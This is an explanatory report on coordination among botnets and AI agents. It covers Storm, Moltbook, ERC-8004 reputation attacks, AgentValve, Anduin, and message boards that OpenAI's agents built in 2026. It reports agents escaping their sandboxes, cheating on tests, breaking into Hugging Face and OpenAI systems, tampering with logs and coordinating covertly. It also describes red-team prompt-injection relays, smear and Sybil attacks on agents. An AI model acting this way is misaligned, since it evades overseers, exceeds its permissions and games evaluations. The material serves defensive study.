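Several groups considered using Sybils to disrupt Storm as well as to observe it, including Davis, Fernandez and colleagues (2008), in *Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet*. Holz and colleagues tried surrounding one of Storm's keys with Sybils to stop bots finding the instructions stored under it. This had worked on Kad, but it failed against Storm because Overnet and Storm's own network spread copies widely instead of keeping them near the key. Wide copying, which has been proposed to protect honest files on IPFS, therefore also protected the criminals' instructions.

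Flooding the key with false entries worked better. Within minutes, Storm's entries almost disappeared from normal searches, but an exhaustive search could still find them, and they came back when the flood stopped. So defenders would have had to keep flooding all of Storm's keys. On Overnet, this would also have filled ordinary users' computers with false entries.

### Did closing channels reduce coordination?

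Nazario's *Botnet Tracking* gives the most direct evidence that surveillance drove botnets off IRC. Nazario tracked botnets for Arbor Networks, a company that sells protection against attacks. He reports that the move to web-based and peer-to-peer control sped up in the year before he wrote, partly because more people were tracking botnets. Botnet operators also warned each other about networks where researchers were watching. His explanation is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement, and he also attributes the move to competition between criminals.

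Researchers never saw most botnet activity on IRC. Nazario compared more than 102,000 attacks recorded by Arbor's customers with the attack orders that volunteers had logged inside botnets. The volunteers' logs accounted for only about 2% of the attacks. Some attacks couldn't be matched because Arbor's data hid their targets, but the volunteers clearly missed many. Nazario says that investigations also suffered when two volunteers, each pretending to be a criminal, misled each other.

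Botnets that moved away from IRC were still partly visible. A peer-to-peer bot has to tell others about its contacts, so Holz and colleagues could list Storm's machines more completely than most trackers could list the members of an IRC botnet. But on IRC, researchers could sometimes read the operators' messages and even talk to them. Nazario found that web-based and peer-to-peer botnets removed this contact, so researchers had to infer who was in charge from the program itself.

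The larger change was that botnets became harder to shut down. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, ran for 23 years before police and security companies disrupted it in 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its long survival to the peer-to-peer design. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the defenders manipulated the bots' contact lists and took down the web addresses that supplied their malicious programs. This interrupted two ways of reaching the machines at once.

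The Kimwolf botnet swamped I2P in February 2026. Benjamin Brundage, who runs a company that tracks botnets, told KrebsOnSecurity that Kimwolf's operators were testing I2P and Tor as backups in case defenders took down their control servers. On 19 March, American authorities seized domains and servers used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). But a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February and stored the addresses of its control servers on the Ethereum blockchain, Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV*. Investigators can read a public blockchain, but they can't have its records deleted the way they can have a domain seized.

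These cases suggest that closing a channel stops coordination only if the participants have no other way to meet. Otherwise it interrupts them for a while, and may push them onto another network and harm its honest users, as happened with I2P. No one counted all botnets before and after the closures, so it is unclear whether coordination fell overall. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 also returned after being cleared. Someone who finds an unauthorised board could first copy its contents and identify the agents' principals, then close it and stop the agents at the same time. However, the agents can do more harm while the investigation continues.

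### Agents don't need a master

Bots connected to an address in their program and took commands from an operator. AI agents can start cooperating without an operator and can choose their own place to communicate, such as a shared document or a comment field. There may then be no operator to arrest and no address in the program for defenders to extract.

Holz and colleagues' method for studying Storm might still help. A company could run many copies of its agent on the same task in isolation and watch where they try to leave messages for each other. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of one model often settled on the same answer without communicating, so copies of an agent might also settle on the same meeting place. But an agent's choice depends on its instructions and what it has read, so these trials would miss some places.

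Detection by similarity carries over less well to AI agents, because honest copies of one model also tend to answer alike. If a hotel cuts its prices, a hundred travel agents running on the same model may send it nearly identical requests within seconds. BotSniffer relies on this being rare. With the figures in the example above, the evidence drifts towards an alarm whenever honest clients send similar messages in more than about 46% of rounds. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiments, copies of a model matched more often than that when rewarded for matching, but less often when rewarded for differing. The tasks were too different from ordinary messages to predict a false-alarm rate, but honest agents could plausibly exceed 46%.

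The detector could assume a more realistic rate of similarity among honest agents' messages, but it would then need more evidence. Suppose honest agents' messages are similar in 60% of rounds and colluding agents' messages in 80%. Detecting the colluding agents would then take about 57 rounds on average by Gu and colleagues' formula, compared with 5 under the original assumption that honest agents' messages are similar in 15% of rounds. Fast agents could finish their task long before the detector identified them.

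Defenders could find the right baseline by giving isolated copies of the model the same public information. If five hotels' agents all raise their prices on the same evening, and isolated copies would have done the same, the similarity isn't evidence that the agents exchanged messages. A regulator might still want to act, because guests would pay the higher prices either way, but closing a communication channel might not help if the agents never used one.

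## Open forums and registries for AI agents: Moltbook and ERC-8004

Botnets used networks that other people had built for other purposes. In January 2026, two open services meant for AI agents launched within a day of each other. Moltbook is a forum where only agents are supposed to post, and ERC-8004 is a set of public registries where agents can list themselves and collect reviews. Both let one person register any number of agents, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

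### How agents joined Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January and said an AI had written all of its code. The site resembles Reddit, with posts, votes and topic boards. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that can read its owner's files, install add-ons called skills and run commands on the owner's computer.

The owner sets up the agent, which registers with Moltbook and receives an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request to prove its identity. The owner then claims the agent by posting a message on the social network X. After that, the agent checks the forum about every half hour and decides what to write. The owner still has a lot of influence because they write the files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules.

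Moltbook soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. That average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register and a short script could create millions of agents. Moltbook also did not check that an agent was an AI, so people could post as agents with a simple web request.

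Many Moltbook accounts were inactive. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind the more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments they analysed in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

In February, Moltbook began requiring users to solve a maths problem about lobsters before each post, written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person can. A person can get past it with a script that sends the problem to a model. A correct answer shows that the user had access to a model at the time, but not that the model wrote the post or that a thousand accounts belong to different owners.

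### Posting as any agent

Wiz could count the owners because the database was open to anyone. Moltbook's web pages contained a key to it. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, and it is safe if the database has rules limiting what visitors can read or change, but Moltbook hadn't set those rules. A visitor who copied the key could read every agent's API key and post as that agent. The visitor could also read 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords and keys for other services.

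Wiz reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January. Moltbook's first repair, less than an hour and a half later, hid the agents' keys but still let outsiders edit public posts, which Wiz proved by changing one. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after the report. In those hours, an attacker could have added instructions to a popular post that thousands of agents would read, much as Usenet's forgers replaced other people's articles. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, at least one person did exploit the database to publish a dramatic post under an agent's name, and people took it for the agent's own work.

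Signatures would have limited the damage. Moltbook kept a copy of every API key, so a thief could steal them all in one place. If agents had signed their posts with private keys that never left their own computers, the database would have contained only public keys, and an edited post would have failed signature verification. An intruder who could write to the database might still have replaced the public keys, so agents would also have had to keep their own copies of each other's public keys.

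### Counting spam and planted instructions

The most detailed count of abuse comes from 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*. It downloaded 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted them into harmless and harmful, then divided the harmful ones into three kinds:

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (insults and harassment) | 8,453 | 3.7% |
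| Manipulative (pressure, false authority, urgency) | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands) | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not assigned to a kind | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful posts | 41,793 | 18.28% |

The total of 18.28% is uncertain because most of it is manipulative posts, the category in which the experts who checked a sample of about 400 posts most often disagreed with the model. 10a Labs warns that this category may include too much. The 1.48% is more reliable because a security expert also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious. Some of these posts told agents to install untested skills, send their internet traffic through a stranger's server or run commands on their owners' computers. They appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, so an agent couldn't avoid them by staying away from disreputable boards.

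Two spam campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. That minute would account for about 2% of the posts collected over 17 days.

*Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections in the first 72 hours, and reports that one actor was behind most of the activity. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset covering 78 days, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections. These counts can't show a trend, since the researchers used different collections and may have defined prompt injection differently.

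The collections are also incomplete. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days alone, slightly more than 10a Labs had for 17 days, so 10a Labs missed some posts or collected its data after some had been deleted. While removing personal data, Brach and colleagues found that agents had published API keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases on a site that search engines index, so nobody had to attack the agents to get these secrets.

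Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved the Moltbook team into Meta's AI division. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* found no visible change in daily posts or comments around that date. In June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 (7%) of them "human-verified". It was still running in late November, but it is unclear how many of its agents were still active.

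Moltbook was only partly open. Anyone could join and post without a real name, but nobody could run another Moltbook server, and an agent that left lost its name and its followers. When Meta bought the site, agents and their owners had no more say in the sale than freenode's users had in 2017.

### One message, six agents

The Moltbook figures show how many instructions were planted, but not how many agents followed them. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of this on an internal Microsoft platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and woke up every few minutes. They could post on a forum, send private messages, trade and pay each other. As defences, the platform already limited tool use, blocked agents with poor ratings from certain tools, and made every agent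 wait 30 minutes between posts.

In the first attack, a researcher sent one agent a message framed as a relay game, with instructions to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 language model calls, at the principals' expense.

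Internet worms spread in the same way but need a flaw in a program, whereas this message used only functions the agents were supposed to have. The test covered six agents, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so it doesn't show how far such a message would spread today. But the limit on actions worked without anyone having to recognise the attack.

A second attack turned the platform's voting against an innocent agent. The attacker persuaded one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to agree. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some comments contained invented evidence. One agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes. The rating system could not penalize the attacker, who never posted anything.

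The third was a Sybil attack. Three accounts with official-sounding names wrote to agents about an invented audit, and each account said the other two could confirm it. Many agents checked with those two and then complied. One listed five of its private contacts with summaries of their conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions. A few agents refused, and one of them objected that the accounts' agreement with one another was not a credential.

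Tracing these attacks would have been difficult. In a fourth test, the attacker asked one agent to act as another's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of the attacker's message, and the second replied with its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times a message can be passed on, but a limit stored in the message would fail here because the questionnaire was a new message. The platform would have to record which message prompted which. Microsoft Research's proposed logs of who told what to whom might allow this.

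Some agents became more resistant during the tests. One started posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions only told it to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents read it before they met their first attack. Microsoft calls these early signs and doesn't report how much the attacks' success rate fell. The warnings spread the same way as the smear, through a popular post that other agents believed, so agents could just as easily learn from a false warning to refuse honest partners.

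### The three registries of ERC-8004

Bob's agent might have resisted the three false auditors if it could have looked up their past conduct. ERC-8004 is a standard meant to make such lookups possible. It defines three registries that run as smart contracts, programs stored and executed on a blockchain. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

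The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner controls with a private key. The token links to a registration file that lists details of the agent's services, such as the address of its agent card. No company can take the token away, and the agent keeps its number if it moves to another platform. Freenode's users had no such protection for their names. But the owner can sell the token, and the buyer would get the agent's reviews with it.

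The reputation registry stores reviews, each consisting of a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". Anyone may review an agent except its owner and the accounts authorised to run it. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but they don't have to. They can withdraw a review, but it stays visible.

The validation registry is meant to record verdicts from independent checkers, who might repeat the agent's work with their own money at stake or verify a cryptographic proof of it. By mid-May 2026, nobody had deployed this registry on any of the three blockchains.

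### What the reviews were worth

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and 155,300 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
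| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. Only about 12,000 agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of Ethereum's agents and 54.9% of Base's. Some of these wallets belonged to platforms that register agents for their customers, so this concentration isn't always a sign of abuse. For example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses.

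Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing the funding of reviewers' wallets. A new wallet can't submit a review until someone sends it enough cryptocurrency to pay the fee. The researchers looked up who had first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded the funder's wallet, and so on, ignoring funding from smart contracts. They flagged several reviewers as a group if their funding led back to the same source.

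Wallets funded from the same source can have different owners, such as strangers who bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange or customers of a platform that pays their fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour. The largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels, which honest customers would be unlikely to do. On Base, one reviewer had rated a single agent as many as 1,181 times. Tracing funds can also miss Sybils, because an attacker can fund every wallet from a different source.

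Without the flagged reviews, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, would have no reviews. For the agents that would still have at least one, the flagged reviews had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BSC.

Even one fake review can be enough. The registry's own summary function calculates a plain average, and a review can contain almost any number. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to a target *t* with a single review of:

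*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Suppose the registry accepted only scores from 0 to 100. To raise an average to *t*, the attacker would then need this many perfect scores, rounded up:

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

An agent with ten reviews averaging 85 needs five more perfect scores to reach 90 (10 × 5 / 10 = 5). The median agent needed only one, so the median cost of passing 90 was the price of one review. Agents on Base had received a median of $0.70 in payments, about 259 times that price.

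The ERC-8004 specification warns that averaging everyone's reviews invites Sybil attacks. It requires anyone requesting a summary to choose which reviewers to count, and leaves the filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet, and that any such service would still have to work with reviews that lack evidence. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally use.

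### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and recommend six changes:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide placeholders from searches.
2. Give every label a fixed unit and range, so that nobody averages dollars with percentages.
3. Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
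4. Require each review to refer to a real payment or task, or at least count reviews with and without such evidence separately.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for instance with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
6. Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The first two take little effort and restrict nobody. The third doesn't achieve much by itself. One absurd number barely moves a median, but an attacker can outvote 1,552 honest reviews with slightly more fake ones, each from a new wallet. At Base's prices, that would cost a little over $4, plus whatever it takes to fund the wallets.

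Proof of payment has a similar gap. If Mallory runs both the hotel's agent and the reviewer, he can pay himself, losing only a small fee, and the proof will be valid because the payment is real.

Protection against Sybils therefore depends mainly on the last two recommendations. Deposits and identity checks have the same drawbacks here as in peer-to-peer networks. Grouping by funding source would preserve anonymity, but attackers would learn to hide the source.

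### AgentValve: limiting what a stranger can take

Instead of trying to detect Sybils, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit how much money honest agents can lose to them. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust, in dollars, to agents it has dealt with. It can pay a stranger only through a chain of such links with enough unused trust on each. If Alice's agent wants to pay $8 to a hotel it doesn't know, the payment works as follows:

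1. Her agent finds a route. It trusts the railway's agent for $20, and the railway's agent trusts the hotel's for $10.
2. A smart contract checks the route, pays the hotel directly and reserves $8 on both links.
3. If the hotel delivers, Alice's agent gives positive or neutral feedback, which frees the $8 on each link for other payments. If the hotel cheats, negative feedback uses it up permanently.

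Suppose Mallory has ten thousand accounts, but honest agents have only two links to them, worth $10 each. His accounts may trust each other for millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent must cross one of the two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk with him at any time. SybilGuard used a similar limit on links between honest and fake accounts, but its links stood for friendship, while new links in AgentValve can come from payments that went well.

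Mallory could attack from the other side by posing as a customer. He pays honest agents through long routes, then gives negative feedback to use up the trust along the way. AgentValve makes this expensive, because Mallory only gets a link into the honest part of the network by paying an honest agent and giving positive feedback. It also limits the length of routes. If a route can have at most *H* links, the damage can't exceed:

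trust destroyed ≤ (*H* − 1) × money paid to honest agents

With a limit of four links, $100 in payments could destroy at most $300 of trust.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial workloads and on a network based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybils. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. That's acceptable for a hotel room, but most agent purchases are much smaller. The median payment was one cent in the data behind Anduin, the other proposed repair.

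AgentValve also depends on "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes are honest and that supply the initial trust. A new provider can pay one of them a fee for its first link. Someone has to choose these agents, as someone chose Tor's directory authorities, and a dishonest one could extend large amounts of trust to Mallory. The system also needs honest customers to give feedback before a deadline. Mallory can still earn trust by serving people well for months before he cheats them, though only up to the limit.

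### Anduin: ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments that agents have already made, without needing reviews, deposits or trusted starting agents. The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Their data cover x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web service as part of its request. From 23 March to 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made about 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, to 50,390 providers.

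The basic idea is to ask what else the customers of Bob's usual suppliers buy. For each of those customers, Anduin compares their payments with Bob's:

overlap = sum, over the suppliers they share, of the smaller of the two buyers' payments

rating of the hotel = sum, over those customers, of the smaller of their overlap with Bob and their payments to the hotel

Suppose Bob's agent has paid the railway $10, and Carol's has paid the railway $6 and a hotel $4. Her overlap with Bob is $6, so she adds $4 to the hotel's rating. Mallory creates a fake customer who pays the railway one cent and Mallory's own hotel $1,000. The $1,000 comes back to him, but the fake customer's overlap with Bob is one cent, so his hotel's rating rises by only one cent. To match Carol, he would have to pay the railway $4, which he doesn't get back.

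This is the second of three formulas that Ramji and colleagues propose. The first has a stricter limit but often gives many providers the same rating. The third gives the best predictions. In tests on 813 buyers, it ranked the provider that a buyer paid next first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for ranking providers by their number of customers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a common method that counts shared customers.

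That may not be much in dollars. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, so 20% would be about $7.50, although the 813 buyers in the test may have spent more. Ramji and colleagues also define the cost of an attack for one buyer at a time, but under their formula, a fake customer's payment to a popular railway counts in the ratings of everyone who uses that railway. Mallory could therefore spread the cost over many victims, and the attack would cost him even less if he could use the train tickets.

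The protection also assumes that Mallory controls none of the suppliers that Bob already pays. If he controls one, his fake customers can pay it any amount and he gets the money back. An attacker might therefore start by selling something useful and cheap to as many agents as possible.

Anduin lets agents join without permission or a real name, but it relies on a public record of who pays whom. A competitor could use that record to identify a company's suppliers. The company could prevent this by changing wallets often, but its agents would then lose the history their ratings depend on. Payments also show what agents bought, not whether they were satisfied. An agent that has never bought anything gets no ratings, and a new hotel has none until one of the railway's other customers tries it.

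## The message boards built by OpenAI's agents in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart built message boards and worked out their own conventions for using them, whereas people designed the names, addresses and ratings that agents used on Moltbook and ERC-8004. The OpenAI agents began by posting short notes asking for help and ended by posting signed orders. They ran into several problems that had arisen on IRC and Usenet decades earlier.

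### Notes in a shared package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated environments. Agents often need to install software, so the company ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and let many of these environments use it. The agents could not message each other directly, but they could all reach the same copy of Artifactory.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

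The agents could post without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login details for installing packages, and those details also let them write files. The store could therefore check that a note came from one of the agents, but not which one, and any agent could put any name on a note. Separate login details for each agent would have let the store record who wrote what. The agents would have lost no anonymity that mattered, since they all belonged to OpenAI.

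### A new board in under three days

On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced unusual network activity to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by agents brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, opened an empty replacement on 6 July and stopped giving new agents the shared login.

Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents began leaving messages in the new store the next day. OpenAI logged the first at 16:01 UTC, less than 63 hours after the replacement came online. At around 23:00, an agent that didn't know about these messages started what became the main board. It created folders and put its messages in their names instead of writing notes in files. Any agent allowed to install packages could do this, with or without the old shared login. The store still didn't show who had written a message.

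Clearing the old board removed the messages, but the agents' main model had trained during the weeks when that board existed. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded the model for using improvised channels, and that the model had learned to use them. Botnets also moved when defenders closed their channels, but these agents didn't need an operator to tell them where to go. To keep a board closed, OpenAI would have had to change what agents could write to the store or retrain the model.

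Many of the agents were looking for help with tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the July board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most were trying to cheat on a test of how well models can break into software. In the process, agents escaped their isolated environments, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems, and tampered with records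 of their actions.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first board's beginnings in May. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. Almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the store. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

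Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Some of the agents on the board had run on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. Their counts of keys and signatures are easier to trust than their accounts of the agents' motives, because anyone with the data can test whether a signature fits a key.

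### Names, replies and mailboxes

The agents' usual tool for reading the store listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so they began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of the list. Next came the type of message and usually the sender's handle. For instance, agent 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 a question in a message that began `zzASK9180_TO_LIBRAW42535` and ended `REPLY_zzANSWER9180`. The ending was the text LIBRAW42535 was to start its reply with. The reply began `zzANSWER9180_FROM_LIBRAW42535`, so 9180 could find it by searching for its own handle.

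Agents often named themselves after their tasks. The founder of the main board was PHASEONE10841. When another agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later, it called itself PHASEONE with a different ending to avoid confusion. OpenAI had that ending removed, so the investigators write the name as PHASEONE[big]. Other agents that shared a task had names that differed by a single letter, such as 23619B and 23619E. Readers could tell from these names who was working on what, but could easily mix them up. IRC servers at least refused a nickname already in use, but the store had no list of handles to check.

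By 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, so searching it for replies was slow. One agent created a mailbox folder and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently unaware of the first attempt. It asked others to put their replies in a folder called `zzINBOX23619E`, and received its first message from another agent about five hours after that. The idea then spread by imitation. Mailboxes kept messages tidy but not private, and one agent looked inside another's before making its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

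No one wrote a standard for any of this. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, possibly because most were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. That similarity may also explain why different agents invented the board and the mailbox twice. Agents from different companies would probably need more explicit rules.

Pattern searches of the main board give a rough idea of how often the agents used each convention up to 13 July. A message can appear in more than one row.

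| Convention | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed message | Names the sender or the recipient | 24,778 messages |
| Mailbox | Collects messages for one agent in a folder | 19,504 messages |
| Divided file | Spreads a long file over many folder names | 5,161 files |
| Coordination message | Assigns work, or tells others to go ahead or stop | 3,810 messages |
| Signed message | Proves who holds the key for a handle | 429 messages |

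The investigators think that the number of addressed messages is too low, because their search recognised only some of the formats.

### Who gave the orders

A few agents organised much of the work. PHASEONE10841 was running out of computing budget, so it handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which had far more left. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

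PHASEONE10841 accepted another agent as a successor because that agent said it had the same task and a large budget. Nobody had appointed the agent, and the board could not verify either claim, so an impostor could have said the same thing and received the notes.

Agents followed such orders even when doing so put their own tasks at risk. PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' tasks. One recruit agreed at first, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated assignments from the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the model's training in collaboration could explain this, but they did not investigate that explanation.

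Orders from other agents were only one of several reasons agents joined the Hugging Face attack. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour found that 25 had a direct assignment or were following a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about how their test would be scored. Many would probably have joined without an order, so cutting off only the coordinators might not have stopped them.

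### HOLD and VETO

The agents also invented control messages. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file or job and post HOLD to make others leave it alone. GO approved a plan, and either VETO or STOP blocked it.

These rules sometimes worked well. A team that was trying to cheat on the test had agreed that only one member, B, would write a certain file in the store. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Another member, D, had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. It remembered that a teammate had once waited before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and invited objections. Nobody objected, so D replaced the file. When B returned, it thanked D.

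This procedure depended on D's honesty. An attacker could use it to take over a file while the file's owner was out of contact, much as people took over IRC channels during netsplits. B could lose contact because the agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted.

In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and posted on the board asking for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The first agent obeyed the veto, even though both agents were taking part in unauthorised work.

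The procedure failed when an agent announced a riskier plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. The average traffic gives an idea of how unlikely a reply was:

messages and files per hour ≈ 70,000 / 121 ≈ 580

average time between them ≈ 3,600 / 580 ≈ 6 seconds

About six other messages or files would have arrived within the 40 seconds. To object in time, an agent had to check the board, notice the plan among the other traffic, think about it and post a veto. Silence was therefore weak evidence of agreement. A safer protocol would require approval from particular agents and block the plan if they didn't answer. But one crashed agent could then hold up everyone else, so the agents would also need a rule for replacing it.

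Nothing in the store enforced a HOLD. One agent chose to respect a hold even though it noted that many others were violating it. Another found that someone had changed a file it had put on hold, and suspected somebody "reckless or malign". Unlike IRC servers, which checked control messages, the store accepted any change that its ordinary permissions allowed. It also didn't show the second agent who had made the change.

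### An accidental impersonation

On 13 July, around 07:00 UTC, an agent admitted on the board that it had confused two handles and posted under another agent's name. Its message had triggered an action it didn't intend. Another agent worried that someone might do the same on purpose, since anyone could post under any name.

An important coordinator, CDA23, responded with a new policy requiring signatures on future GO messages. It used Ed25519, a common public-key signature scheme. In the agents' encoding, a public key took 43 characters and a signature 86, so both fitted into a folder name. CDA23 posted its public key on the board with its handle. It then ended each order it signed with the marker `__S` and the signature, so readers could check the signature against the key.

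Wijk and colleagues date the first key to 07:33. By 09:51, at least 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages. CDA23 sent 90 of these, and the five busiest signers sent 260, or 61%. One agent planned to save its signature for important permissions and acknowledgements, which may be why so few messages were signed.

The agents adopted signatures far faster than Usenet users adopted Cancel-Lock. An agent that saw a signed message could immediately write a program to check its signature, although some had trouble with incompatible versions of cryptographic software.

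### Keys without a root of trust

CDA23's signatures proved that each message came from whoever held the key posted under that handle, but not that the same agent had used the handle before 13 July. If an impostor had posted a key under CDA23's name first, the impostor's signatures would have passed the same check. Usenet administrators who accepted signed commands chose which keys to trust, and for which newsgroups. The agents could get keys only from the board, where anyone could post one.

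Having agents vouch for each other's keys would have helped little, since one agent could have vouched for itself under many names. OpenAI could have provided a root of trust by giving each agent a key at the start of the test. It would then have known which agent signed each order, and could have withdrawn an agent's key.

Someone could also copy an old signed order and resend it, because its signature would still be valid. The agents' format had no separate field for a date or serial number, but many of their messages contained what looks like the time, which would protect a signed order if the reader checked it. Restarts could return an agent to an earlier state, and one agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. An agent that lost its private key this way would have to publish a new public key, and others couldn't distinguish it from an impostor doing the same.

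Some agents checked signatures. One verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones before posting its approval of a plan. Another saw a message that appeared to carry the signature of an agent called FreshX, considered verifying it, but ran the requested script without doing so. It then reported that it had acted on signed authority. The signature may well have been genuine, but a forged one would also have worked. Ordinary software could have prevented this by rejecting unverified orders before the model read them.

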